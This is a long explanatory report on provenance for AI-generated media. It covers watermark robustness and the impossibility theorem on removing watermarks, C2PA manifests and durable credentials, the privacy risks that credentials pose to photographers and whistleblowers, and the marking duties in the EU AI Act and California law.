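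Audio watermarks have similar weaknesses. The survey *SoK* (2025) tried 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations and found no audio watermark that withstood them all. Some may still be adequate for recordings that people only compress and share, since a watermark that fails a severe test can still pass the ordinary ones.

These results limit what a missing mark can prove. The reliability of a detected mark depends instead on the false positive rate and on how hard the mark is to forge.

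### The "Watermarks in the Sand" theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether a better design could ever make removal impossible. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the content significantly worse. A "weak" watermark has to resist only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. Their theorem says that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

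1. **The attacker can judge quality.** For a request x and an output y, the attacker can find out Q(x, y), a score from 0 to 1 for how well y answers x.
2. **The attacker can make suitable random changes.** Each change has at least some fixed probability ε of keeping the quality as high as before. A series of such changes can also lead from any good output to any other, without falling into a fixed cycle.

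Under the second assumption, the process has a "mixing time" t, the number of successful changes after which the result hardly depends on the starting point. Because the attacker chooses the changes without knowing the watermark's secret key, the output after t successful changes is almost unrelated to the key, and the detector flags it about as often as it flags unmarked content.

If f is the false positive rate, the simplest version of the theorem gives the attacker a success probability of about

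(1 − f) / 2

after a number of attempted changes proportional to t/ε. The factor of one half appears because this version covers only starting outputs of at least median quality. A fuller version brings the probability close to 1 − f, which is the highest possible, since the detector flags even unmarked content with probability f. With a false positive rate of 1%, the two versions give about 49.5% and 99%.

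The attacker does not need to know which watermark the provider used. But the theorem guarantees only an output of equal quality, which may have a different meaning. That is enough for a student who wants any essay that would earn the same grade, but less useful to a forger who needs a particular picture to keep its exact appearance.

Zhang and colleagues did not study weak watermarks, so the theorem does not rule out a mark that reliably survives compression, cropping and other limited edits. Nor does it show that t is small enough for an attack to be practical. Some requests have only one good answer, which leaves no room for either random changes or a watermark.

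Experiments on text and images supported the theorem. After a model altered 200 images marked with Stable Signature, the average p-value for detecting the watermark rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and picture quality fell slightly. The researchers regard the image results as preliminary because the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the one that generated them.

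In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions using three text watermarks. To see whether the changes erased all trace of the starting point, they asked language models which of two originals an altered text came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, some after as many as 1,000 edits. The best automatic judge of quality matched human judgements only about 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but in only about 10% after people checked that the quality had not dropped.

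The second study shows that the assumptions held poorly for text with the models of the time. Zhang and colleagues expected them to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since both studies. The slow mixing that Harel-Canada and colleagues found also gives little reason to think image watermarks are safe. An attack aimed at a particular watermark does not need to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the NeurIPS entries succeeded without a general method.

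### Finding a stripped record again

A watermark has room for only a little data, but that is enough for an identification number that leads to a full manifest. C2PA calls the combination of signed metadata with watermarks and fingerprints "Durable Content Credentials". For the flooded-street picture, it would work roughly like this:

1. The generator hides an identification number in the pixels. It has to do this before computing the hash, because the watermark changes the picture.
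2. It signs and attaches the manifest as usual, and keeps a copy in a database under the same number.
3. A platform removes the attached manifest.
4. A checker reads the number from the pixels and fetches the stored manifest.
5. The checker hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

If the platform removed only the metadata, the hashes match and the checker has recovered the full proof. If the platform also compressed the picture, the hashes do not match, but a person can still compare the picture with the thumbnail of the original in the stored record. This comparison would also reveal if someone had copied the watermark onto an unrelated picture.

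C2PA notes that a fingerprint can lead to the stored record in the same way. Both methods work only if the database remains available and strangers can query it. Young and colleagues say it is still unclear whether organisations should combine their databases in one place or link them in a decentralised system.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a system in which the watermark and the fingerprint both lead to a stored manifest.

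The checker first looks for an attached manifest, with three possible results: the manifest's hash matches the file, the hash does not match, or there is no manifest. The watermark check has five possible results. The mark may lead to a stored manifest with a matching hash, to one with a different hash, or to no manifest. The detector may also find no mark or be unavailable. The fingerprint check has the same five kinds of result. The three checks give 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60 that attacks or errors could produce.

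| Attached manifest | High confidence | Low | Lowest | No conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matches | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Hash does not match | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| No manifest | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 60 |

The table counts kinds of result, so it does not mean that a third of all files would give high confidence.

Twenty combinations give high confidence. In 16 of them, the attached manifest is valid, which is enough whatever the other checks find. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or does not match the file, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. A picture can therefore still reach high confidence after somebody has replaced its original manifest.

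A watermark alone cannot justify high confidence because it is designed to survive changes. If someone altered a street name in the flood picture, the watermark would still be readable, so it cannot show that the picture is the one the provider signed. The hash can show this, but any change to the file breaks the match, and the checker cannot tell from the mismatch whether a platform compressed the picture or a forger rewrote a sign.

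In eight of the study's combinations, a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The study classifies these cases as only possible matches that need human review. This seems stricter than the cryptography requires, because an exact hash match should be equally strong however the checker found the manifest.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the rest. Investigators could still see the weaker evidence. This would protect the public from overinterpreting a stray watermark or a false fingerprint match. But a tool that followed the advice strictly would show nothing for most compressed pictures and screenshots, including many that still have a readable AI watermark. Such a watermark can be good evidence that an AI system took part, and a tool could report this without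 suggesting that the file is unchanged, which the watermark cannot prove.

### Reversal attacks and ways to display results

A reversal attack, as Young and colleagues call it, makes a genuine recording appear synthetic or an AI picture appear genuine. Examples include a trivial AI edit that discredits a real photograph and an AI picture signed with a stolen certificate.

Since better cryptography cannot prevent a misleading but accurate label, many of the proposed remedies concern what viewers see:

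- Checking tools show which part of the picture changed, next to a thumbnail of the original.
- Platforms let people download the complete manifest, even if the feed shows only a short label.
- Tools warn viewers when a manifest comes from a poorly protected device, and reject certificates known to be stolen.
- Where the law requires visible marks, everyone uses the same design, and software checks whether a visible mark agrees with the signed record.
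- A tool that cannot reach a firm conclusion explains why.

The thumbnail and the edited region depend on the manifest, so they can't be shown if a platform has stripped it and left only the watermark. A watermark that leads to a stored manifest would solve this, provided the retouching tool had stored one.

It is also unclear how well viewers would understand such displays. Showing the edited region helps when someone has removed a bin from a beach photo, but viewers may not know whether a change to a uniform or a road sign matters. Young and colleagues call for research on how people interpret these signals, and for platforms to adopt a consistent design based on that research.

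### Manifests and watermarks that contradict each other

A file can also carry conflicting signals. Nemecek and colleagues describe an AI-generated picture whose watermark correctly identifies it as synthetic, but whose valid manifest records only that somebody edited it in a photo program. They call this an "Integrity Clash". It can happen without anyone breaking the cryptography, because the C2PA standard does not require signers to declare that a picture came from an AI system.

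Researchers signed 500 watermarked AI images twice, once with a manifest that disclosed the AI origin and once with a manifest that omitted it. They then checked an example on Verify, the public checking site for Content Credentials, which reads manifests but does not look for watermarks. With the first manifest, the site identified the picture as AI-generated. With the second, it presented the same picture as edited by a person and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the researchers' own certificate.

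The proposed remedy is to compare the two signals. If a valid manifest does not mention AI but the detector finds an AI watermark, the tool reports a contradiction. This rule classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. Of those, 1,500 had gone through compression, cropping or the simulated screenshot before signing.

The perfect score in this experiment may not hold in practice, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection and used a single, very robust watermark. If a weaker watermark were lost, only the misleading manifest would remain, and the comparison would detect nothing wrong. The researchers also didn't test genuine camera photographs with valid manifests, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rule would falsely flag them.

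When a picture's watermark indicates AI involvement but its manifest does not, the contradiction alone does not show which is misleading. The picture may be an AI image with an incomplete manifest. It may also be a real photograph that someone retouched with a tool that adds a watermark, then exported from a program that recorded only an ordinary edit. Or someone may have forged the watermark. A person would have to look at the picture and its history to decide.

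Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require programs to look for existing watermarks before signing a new manifest. This would catch some omissions, including accidental ones, when the manifest is created. However, a photo-editing program would need access to many providers' detectors, and several providers do not yet offer one to the public.

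## What each layer reveals about the people who use it

A signal that survives distribution can also expose the person who made the file. When a platform deletes a manifest, it makes the file harder to check but also removes any name or location the manifest contained. A watermark that links to a stored copy of the manifest can let people recover that information.

| Layer | What it can reveal about a person | Who can learn it |
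|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Which model they used | Anyone with the detector |
| Inference service, one shared key | Which provider's model they used | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Inference service, a key per customer | Which customer they are | The provider |
| Inference service, log | Account, prompts and outputs | The provider, and anyone who obtains the log |
| Operating system | Apps, files and edits, including unpublished work | Anyone who obtains the record |
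| Trusted execution environment | The prompt, or details of the user's own device | The party that checks the evidence |
| Capture device | Time, place, equipment and sometimes a name | Anyone with the file |

A mark in the weights reveals the least about users, because it identifies only the model. It could still narrow down who wrote a text if few people used that model.

### Watermarks and customer keys

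A service's watermark may reveal only that the text came from that service. The published version of SynthID-Text puts no message in the text, and its detector returns only a score. But Nemecek and colleagues describe two ways a service could trace text to a customer. It could give each customer a separate key and test which key matches the text. It could also use a multi-bit watermark, in which a short message, such as an account number, determines which key or word list the service uses. A 20-bit message can distinguish about a million accounts.

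Tracing a text to one of a million customers requires a much stricter threshold than detecting a mark, because at a false positive rate of 1% per key, about 10,000 wrong keys would match any text. A strong mark can meet that stricter threshold. In the earlier one-round example, a 200-word text has about 150 ones under the right key and about 100 under any other. A given wrong key has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 150, so the company could try a million keys and almost never name the wrong customer. If the text were very predictable, the company would need a much longer passage.

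Anthropic says that nothing in Claude's watermark or its key would let anyone trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat. This fits the published method, but Nemecek and colleagues say that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones. That may be slightly too strong. A shared key should bias two customers' answers to the same prompt in the same direction, so repeating prompts many times might show whether they share a key. Even then, the test could not rule out separate keys for a few selected customers.

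An auditor would have to establish how many keys exist, how the company assigns and replaces them, and who holds them. Nemecek and colleagues note that auditors already examine key management in other security-critical fields, but none has this access to a text watermark. Users also suspected hidden marks before Claude had a watermark. In 2025, people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI described as a by-product of training.

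Anthropic makes the same promise about the signed credentials on Claude's files. Outsiders can check this one much more easily, because any C2PA tool can open a credential and show its contents.

Image watermarks can hold much longer messages than text watermarks. Thirty-three bits are enough to give every living person a different number, and the Pixel Seal mark in the earlier test held 256 bits. Someone who reads a number from a picture needs access to the database behind it to tell whether the number identifies a product, a file or a customer.

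### Stored conversations and device records

A shared watermark key does not keep users anonymous if the provider also stores their conversations. The provider could detect its mark in a leaked memo, search those conversations for the same passages and find the account. Anthropic's denial covers the watermark and the key, but not what such a search could find. The stored conversations also include prompts and answers that the user never published, which a court or a hacker might obtain.

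A record kept by the operating system could cover even more private work. Nobody can predict which essay or picture someone will later question, so the system would have to record all of them as the user worked. The record of one essay might include abandoned drafts, passages copied from private messages and the names of other open files. A record of keystrokes would also capture passwords unless the system left them out. Keeping the record on the device would limit who could see it, but an employer that manages the laptop or a border officer who unlocks it might still read it.

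### Attested servers and phones

When a provider attests its own server, the report describes the provider's hardware and code, not the user. But the user may have to reveal the prompt. In the earlier example, the newspaper needed it to confirm that the picture came from that prompt. Recording only the prompt's hash doesn't hide the prompt completely, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the hashes. Guessing works much better for short prompts than for long ones.

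When the attested device is a phone, it belongs to the user. If any part of the evidence stays the same between requests, whoever receives it can recognise the phone.

Google designed the Pixel 10's signing to limit this risk. Lynch and Hanna describe the protections, which work as follows:

1. The phone creates a new pair of keys for each photo.
2. It requests a certificate without using the owner's account. Signing in is the more common approach, but it would leave a record on Google's servers that links a person to their certificates.
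3. Google's certificate authority checks the phone and the app, not the owner. A no-logging policy covers IP addresses and other information that could tie the certificate to the user.
4. The phone signs one photo and does not use the key or certificate again.

Without the fresh keys, someone could link a photo that a person posted under their own name to one they posted anonymously, because both would contain the same public key. Even with new keys and certificates, the photos may still share a place, an unusual view or a time pattern that could link them.

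Lynch and Hanna write that neither Google nor anyone else can use the credentials to link a user's images to the user or to one another. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, cautions that one-use certificates do not stop the issuer from recognising and tracing each certificate it issued. Both claims can be true if Google keeps no record of which phone received which certificate. In that case, cryptography protects the photographer from other viewers, but only Google's policy protects the photographer from Google. Outsiders cannot verify that policy, just as they cannot verify Anthropic's use of keys.

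### What a signed photo contains

Capture credentials can hold the most revealing information, because anyone who receives the file can read it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists latitude, longitude and altitude, the date and time, the make and model of the camera and lens, and a depth map of the scene among the details they can include. A social media label may show viewers only a line or two of this, but C2PA's design gives every system that handles the file access to all the unredacted details.

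The core standard included assertions about identified people until January 2024, when version 2.0 removed them to separate how a file was made from who made it. A month later, a new body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took over the work on identity. Its identity assertion lets a person or organisation attach a verified identity to a manifest, based on, for example, a driving licence, a professional credential or a social media account. Some artists and news organisations want this to get credit for their work or because they consider their name the best reason to trust it.

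The core standard excludes names, but the optional CAWG extension weakens that protection. A product can follow the core standard and still put its user's name in every file.

### Redaction

C2PA allows an editor to delete sensitive assertions from a signed file. Suppose the manifest of a flood photograph contains the location of the photographer's home:

1. The photographer or a newsroom opens the file in a program that supports redaction.
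2. The program deletes the assertion that contains the location. If the same assertion also describes the camera, the program can copy the camera details into a new assertion.
3. It adds a new manifest that records the deletion, and signs it.

C2PA keeps a deleted assertion's label so that people and software can judge whether the removal was acceptable, but the label also shows anyone who checks the file what kind of information was deleted. The list of actions also stays, so a viewer can still learn that someone cropped the picture. Redaction does not remove the original signature or its certificate, so if a camera reuses one certificate, a viewer can still link the photo to others from that camera.

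An organisation can also encrypt sensitive details instead of deleting them. C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of an assertion about the capture device, which a company could encrypt and store under its own label. The company can read the details later, but so can anyone else who gets the decryption key.

Redacting a manifest changes only that copy. C2PA warns in its own harms assessment that a watermark or fingerprint may lead to an earlier manifest that still contains the sensitive information, so the feature that restores stripped manifests can also undo a redaction. C2PA (2024) recommends that tools make such lookups optional and explain the risk, and that creators be able to delete manifests from a database or stop others from searching for them. These measures work only where database operators adopt them, and they don't affect copies already downloaded.

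### Hiding which certificate signed

Redaction leaves the signer's certificate visible, a problem covered by a project in Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*. Paquin considers four people who might need protection: a news agency photographer who documents human rights abuses, a newspaper's confidential source, a whistleblower with a certificate from their employer, and an artist who works under a pseudonym.

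C2PA currently accepts only X.509 certificates, which the issuing authority can always recognise. Adding a more private identity credential to the manifest doesn't solve the problem. Paquin's earlier *C2PA Signer Privacy* explains that the X.509 signature still covers the whole manifest and remains linkable.

Paquin compares four solutions:

- **A pseudonymous certificate.** The artist creates a certificate without any authority and publishes it on a website. Viewers can confirm that the same artist signed several works, but nobody vouches for the artist.
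- **One-use certificates.** The signer gets a new certificate for every file, as the Pixel does.
- **BBS signatures.** An issuer signs a credential with several facts about a person, such as their name, employer and role. From this the person can derive a proof that reveals only the facts they choose, and neither viewers nor the issuer can link one proof to another. The IETF is standardising BBS.
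- **Zero-knowledge proofs over ordinary certificates.** The device signs the file as usual. Software then replaces the visible signature with a proof that a valid one exists, and hides the certificate's serial number, public key and dates.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that the file has not changed, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate was valid when the software anonymised the file. The software can name the authority or prove only that the authority belongs to a trusted group.

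| Method | What it still reveals | To whom | Support in the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Which files have the same signer | Everyone | Yes |
| One-use certificate | Which certificate signed which file | The issuer | Yes |
| BBS signature | The facts the signer discloses | Everyone | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The authority, or a group that includes it | Everyone | Partial: ordinary signing, but new software to check the proof |

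The facts that remain can be enough to identify someone. A news agency may have many members worldwide but only one photographer in a besieged town, so "a member of this news agency" could identify that photographer. A whistleblower who names their employer as the authority reveals that the recording came from someone with a company certificate. The original file is still dangerous too, since anyone who obtains it can read the certificate that the anonymised copy hides.

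Paquin has released a prototype of both the BBS and the zero-knowledge methods. The BBS part uses a demonstration issuer and a toy credential, while the zero-knowledge part anonymises a file signed in the usual way. Existing verification tools would need changes to read the results, so the prototype cannot yet protect people who publish through ordinary channels.

### People who film abuses

Recording the time and place of footage of an abuse makes it more useful as evidence, but also helps the abuser find the person who filmed it. WITNESS (2021) argued that provenance tools should be optional, should not depend on identity, and should not become a legal or practical requirement for being trusted online.

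WITNESS published a report on these risks in July 2026 that includes seven fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every exported file through the CAWG extension, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu. She later films managers confronting workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

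In another scenario, a human rights organisation leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone but openly signs other work with the same unusual tool. A hostile government searches a public index of manifests and finds the tool's signature on both. Few other people in the region use that tool, so the government can combine the match with what it knows about the organisation's presence there to identify who made the footage.

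Hiding the certificate might not prevent this, because an assertion can also name the tool. A widely used camera app reveals much less than a specialised one, since many more people could have used it. WITNESS also describes a government that collects manifests from a photographer's published work and uses them to map months of the photographer's movements, although no single file is especially sensitive.

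The quoted scenarios depend on signed metadata and the services around it, although Techdirt blames watermarks in its headline. A watermark that indicates only that AI took part would not contain the filmmaker's name. The scenarios show that such exposure can happen without anyone breaking a signature or stealing a key, but not how often it happens.

C2PA can reply that the filmmaker's software ignored its guidance. The standard is optional and does not require sensitive information. Since version 2.0, the assertions that C2PA controls cannot include explicit personal information. In its guidance, C2PA also calls for clear consent and recommends a preview of what a tool will record. When the World Privacy Forum asked about forged content, a C2PA drafter similarly said that people should judge the specifications separately from the products that use them.

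This defence of the specification is fair, but it does not help the filmmaker. C2PA acknowledges that tools may automatically add sensitive information and that governments may misuse the system for surveillance. It also lists the possible harm of AI tools putting sign-in details in credentials. The World Privacy Forum adds that C2PA's designers cannot enforce proper use of the standard.

Small news organisations could control the settings by running their own signing tool. But C2PA says this may be harder for them now that version 2.0 requires signers to join its trust list. Many will therefore depend on the choices of a larger software company.

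WITNESS still supports provenance, but wants safeguards that protect the people who record events as well as the evidence. At the launch of the report, Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

### Records of who checked a file

Checking a file can also expose the person who checks it. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the public tool deletes an uploaded file after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it, called a "media signature", for 24 hours. Users have to sign in, so Google can link a check to an account at the time, though it is unclear whether Google keeps that link. A journalist checking a confidential video would also have to send Google the whole file, even though Google deletes it afterwards.

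Anthropic's file checker avoids this by running in the browser, but an organisation using its text detector has to send the text to Anthropic's service. In its help page on marking, Anthropic does not state how long it keeps submitted text.

Credentials can also create records even if the user never uploads the file. WITNESS warns that signing tools may contact outside servers to get a time-stamp or store a manifest, and that checking tools may contact them to validate a file. Each request can leave a log entry with an IP address, an approximate location and a time. C2PA replies that its specifications favour information embedded in the file and avoid fetching outside data during normal playback. The Pixel's internal clock removes the need to request a time-stamp from a server.

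One-use certificates make certificate checks more revealing, because each request asking the authority whether a certificate is still valid concerns exactly one photograph. A checker can avoid the request by relying on a status record stored in the manifest, but that record cannot include a later revocation, such as Nikon's. If the authority publishes a complete list of revoked certificates, the checker could instead download it and search it privately.

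### Anonymous signing and misused keys

Records that could identify a photographer can also help an authority stop a forger. If a forger signs 100 false pictures with one ordinary certificate, the authority can revoke it and invalidate all of them. With one-use certificates, revoking the one on a known fake leaves the other 99 pictures unaffected. The authority can find the other certificates only if it has a record of which phone received each one.

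Google can still refuse new certificates to phones with outdated software or an unregistered app, without knowing who owns the phones. This can stop further forgeries once Google understands the flaw, but it can't distinguish earlier fakes from genuine photos and may also exclude honest owners of the same phones.

Zero-knowledge proofs also make it harder to check whether the authority has revoked a certificate, because they hide the serial number that checkers normally look up. In Paquin's design, the proof shows that the certificate was valid when the software anonymised the file. If someone discovers a week later that a forger had stolen the key, the anonymised picture can still pass. Checkers could reject every proof from the same authority, but honest witnesses would then lose their credentials too.

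An artist who signs with a pseudonymous certificate is easier to hold to account, because one proven fake casts doubt on everything signed with the same key. But a single mistake that reveals the artist's name also connects that name to everything signed with the key.

Apple's Reference Image seems to favour traceability. Apple can revoke the images from a single compromised sensor, which implies that it can tell which images came from that sensor. A government could demand the same information to identify a witness's phone. The news agency in Paquin's example doesn't want to have this information, so that nobody can force it to name its photographer, but this also means it can't identify a member who signs a fake.

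## Which layer the law makes responsible

Most of the new laws on marking put the main duty on the company that offers an AI system to the public. That company usually runs the inference service or chooses who runs it. California also puts duties on platforms, sites that host models and, from 2028, makers of cameras and recorders.

### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 50(2), providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or AI-altered. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

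A provider is whoever puts the system on the market under their own name, so a start-up that builds the flooded-street generator on another company's model is responsible for marking the pictures. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's material. Spelling correction is probably exempt. Erasing a shop sign is harder to classify, because changing a few pixels can alter what a picture shows.

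People and companies that use AI professionally have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives three dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking, for systems placed on the market after this date; visible labels |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking, for systems already on the market |
| 2 February 2027 | Interoperable watermark detection, for companies that follow the code of practice |

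The EU added the December date in amendments adopted in July 2026. Slovenia's regulator AKOS points out that the extra time was only for marking, so the other transparency duties applied from August.

The extension ended as planned. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark AI output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) also reported on 2 December that the duty had taken effect. It is too early to tell how many older systems met the deadline.

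Who enforces the law depends on who made the model. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, such as an app that a small company builds on someone else's open-weight model.

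### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to explain how companies can meet these duties. Six independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 180 organisations and individuals, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary for companies, but Article 50 applies to them whether or not they sign.

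The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two kinds of mark for most content because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements.

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required, except for very short text |
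| Plain text over 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
| Very short plain text | Not possible | Not required |

A chatbot's answer of about 100 words can therefore comply with the Code without any mark. A text just above the limit must have a watermark, but a detector may not find it.

Providers may add fingerprinting or logging but cannot rely on either alone. If they keep a log, it must cover only the output, and the Code creates no general duty to store prompts. A provider could use such a log to identify a copied essay, but not to find out what the student had asked for.

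A single mark is enough for some closed products, mainly instructional ones, that do not let users export the output. A provider may also replace the two marks with another method if it can prove to the authorities that the method works at least as well.

The metadata must have a digital signature and, where the system has access to the time, a time-stamp. Signatories must also protect their signing keys, but the Code makes an exception where secure handling is impossible, "for example in a local deployment scenario". The exception is realistic, since a developer can't keep a key secret inside software that runs on somebody else's PC. But it means that metadata can satisfy the Code even if the owner of the PC could have falsified it.

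### Robustness without a pass mark

The Code lists the kinds of handling that marks should survive:

- changes such as compression, conversion to another format, screenshots and replacing words
- changes that shift the content, such as cropping, rotation, paraphrasing and repeated translation
- copying through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a page, or filming a screen.

A watermark that survives the last kind could expose an AI picture that somebody has photographed from a screen with a signing camera.

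Providers must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Marks are judged together, so a watermark may make up for metadata that a platform removes. Plain text has no second mark if translation removes the watermark, so compliance for text will depend heavily on how regulators interpret the limit of technical feasibility.

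The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires accuracy tests on content of different lengths and meanings, including unmarked content or content from other systems. These tests should expose some of the calibration failures that Dao and colleagues found, but companies do not have to report separate results for each secret key. Companies may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they can decide whether to involve outside experts.

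### Marks made upstream and open-weight models

The start-up with the flood generator may use a watermark that the model's developer or a specialist company supplies. It can also rely on that supplier's tests, but remains legally responsible for the result. This suits a service that gets its model through an API, because the model's developer can mark all the output before the service receives it.

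It works less well for downloaded models. The Code encourages model developers to add watermarks "at the model level", but it describes such a watermark as one added while the system runs. That can include a mark added by the software that picks each token, and a user running an open-weight model can leave that mark out. The Code does not require developers to train the mark into the weights.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from other rules but not from Article 50. A developer who publishes a complete open-source image generator must therefore mark its output. A developer who publishes only weights normally supplies a model rather than a system, so the marking duty falls on whoever builds a system with it. Someone who runs the weights at home for private use has no marking duty because they offer no system to anyone.

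The Code normally requires signatories to forbid users from intentionally removing metadata marks. For open-source systems and models, signatories need only describe keeping the marks as good practice in the documentation, because a ban could conflict with the licence. Signatories must also try to preserve metadata on files that users bring to their systems, and must not offer tools for removing marks. The Code only encourages them to keep metadata on platforms they run.

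### Free and shared detection

A provider must offer a free way to check for each kind of mark it uses. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if detection is expensive, but regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must always have free access.

The public must normally be able to check any content it may see. The Code makes a temporary exception for watermarks in plain text, because their detectors may give misleading results. Companies can restrict these detectors to verified experts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

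The checking tool must state whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. On request, it must also let the user download a signed copy of the result that includes the time and a hash of the content. If a university shares this record, a student accused of using AI could use it to show what a detector reported about an exact file.

The remaining problem is finding the right detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

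1. a standard interface through which a checker can send a query to the relevant providers' detectors
2. a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
3. a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join
4. another solution that connects the detectors equally well.

A signpost would avoid the extra false alarms that come from running many detectors, but it has to survive copying and editing and is hard to fit into a short text. A standard interface doesn't need a signpost, but it may have to query many detectors. Since companies can choose different solutions, there may still be no single place to check everything when February arrives.

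### Signatories and Google's reservations

The number of signatories grew from about 190 at the end of July to 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission, but only 103 had signed the section on marking and detection. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. Apple, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the November list.

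Companies that haven't signed the Code must still mark their output. The European Commission says they will have to show that their own measures are adequate, and that different national authorities will assess those measures individually. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Wilson Sonsini calls this a presumption of compliance, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence.

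Google signed the code with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) argues that more rules could work against Europe's aims of competitiveness and simplification while the technology is still changing. Massin also fears that overlapping labels and legal notices will confuse people. This second concern is mainly about visible labels, but it also applies to hidden marks when platforms start to display them, as California will require.

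### California's duties for AI providers

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025 and 2026. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty. Unlike the EU, California requires marks only in images, video and audio, not text.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), in the version that took effect in August, required providers to include a hidden disclosure giving their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Providers also had to offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. The tool was not allowed to reveal personal information found in the file.

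If a provider licensed its system to another company, the contract had to require that company to keep the marking function. The provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the function. This gives a provider some control over customers who run its model themselves, but only if it has an enforceable contract with them.

A further amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment and rewrote the obligations on detection, provenance data and licensees, so some details of the August wording may be out of date.

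### Platforms, hosting sites and cameras

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, added duties for three further groups:

| Who | From | Main duty under AB 853 |
|---|---|---|
| Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 | Find and display standard provenance data, and do not knowingly remove them |
| Sites that host AI models | 1 January 2027 | Do not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required hidden disclosures |
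| Makers of capture devices | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale in California from then on | Embed hidden disclosures by default and give users the option to include them |

The platform duty covers social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. These services must show whether provenance data exist, name the AI system or camera, and let users inspect the details. If the flooded-street picture arrives with a manifest, the platform can no longer discard the manifest after reading it.

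The duty covers only data that follow the widely adopted specifications of an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but a company's own watermark, such as SynthID, may not, even though watermarks survive uploads better. A platform could therefore comply while ignoring a watermark, even when it is the only mark left after a screenshot.

The ban on removal covers digital signatures and data about the system, but not personal data. A C2PA signature covers the whole manifest, so a platform that deletes a photographer's location will have to use C2PA's redaction process to keep the rest of the record valid. AB 853 also excludes information inside a digital signature from its definition of personal provenance data, so the name in a photographer's certificate may stay attached to a photo.

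AI Law Wiki's *California AB 2713 Advances to Assembly Floor* (2026) describes another bill that would raise penalties and change what platforms have to disclose. It is unclear whether the bill became law.

Of these rules, the duty on hosting sites comes closest to regulating the weights themselves. A site such as Hugging Face cannot knowingly offer an image generator that adds no hidden disclosure. But AB 853 doesn't specify whether the site has to look for such generators or may wait for reports, which matters greatly for a site with hundreds of thousands of derived models.

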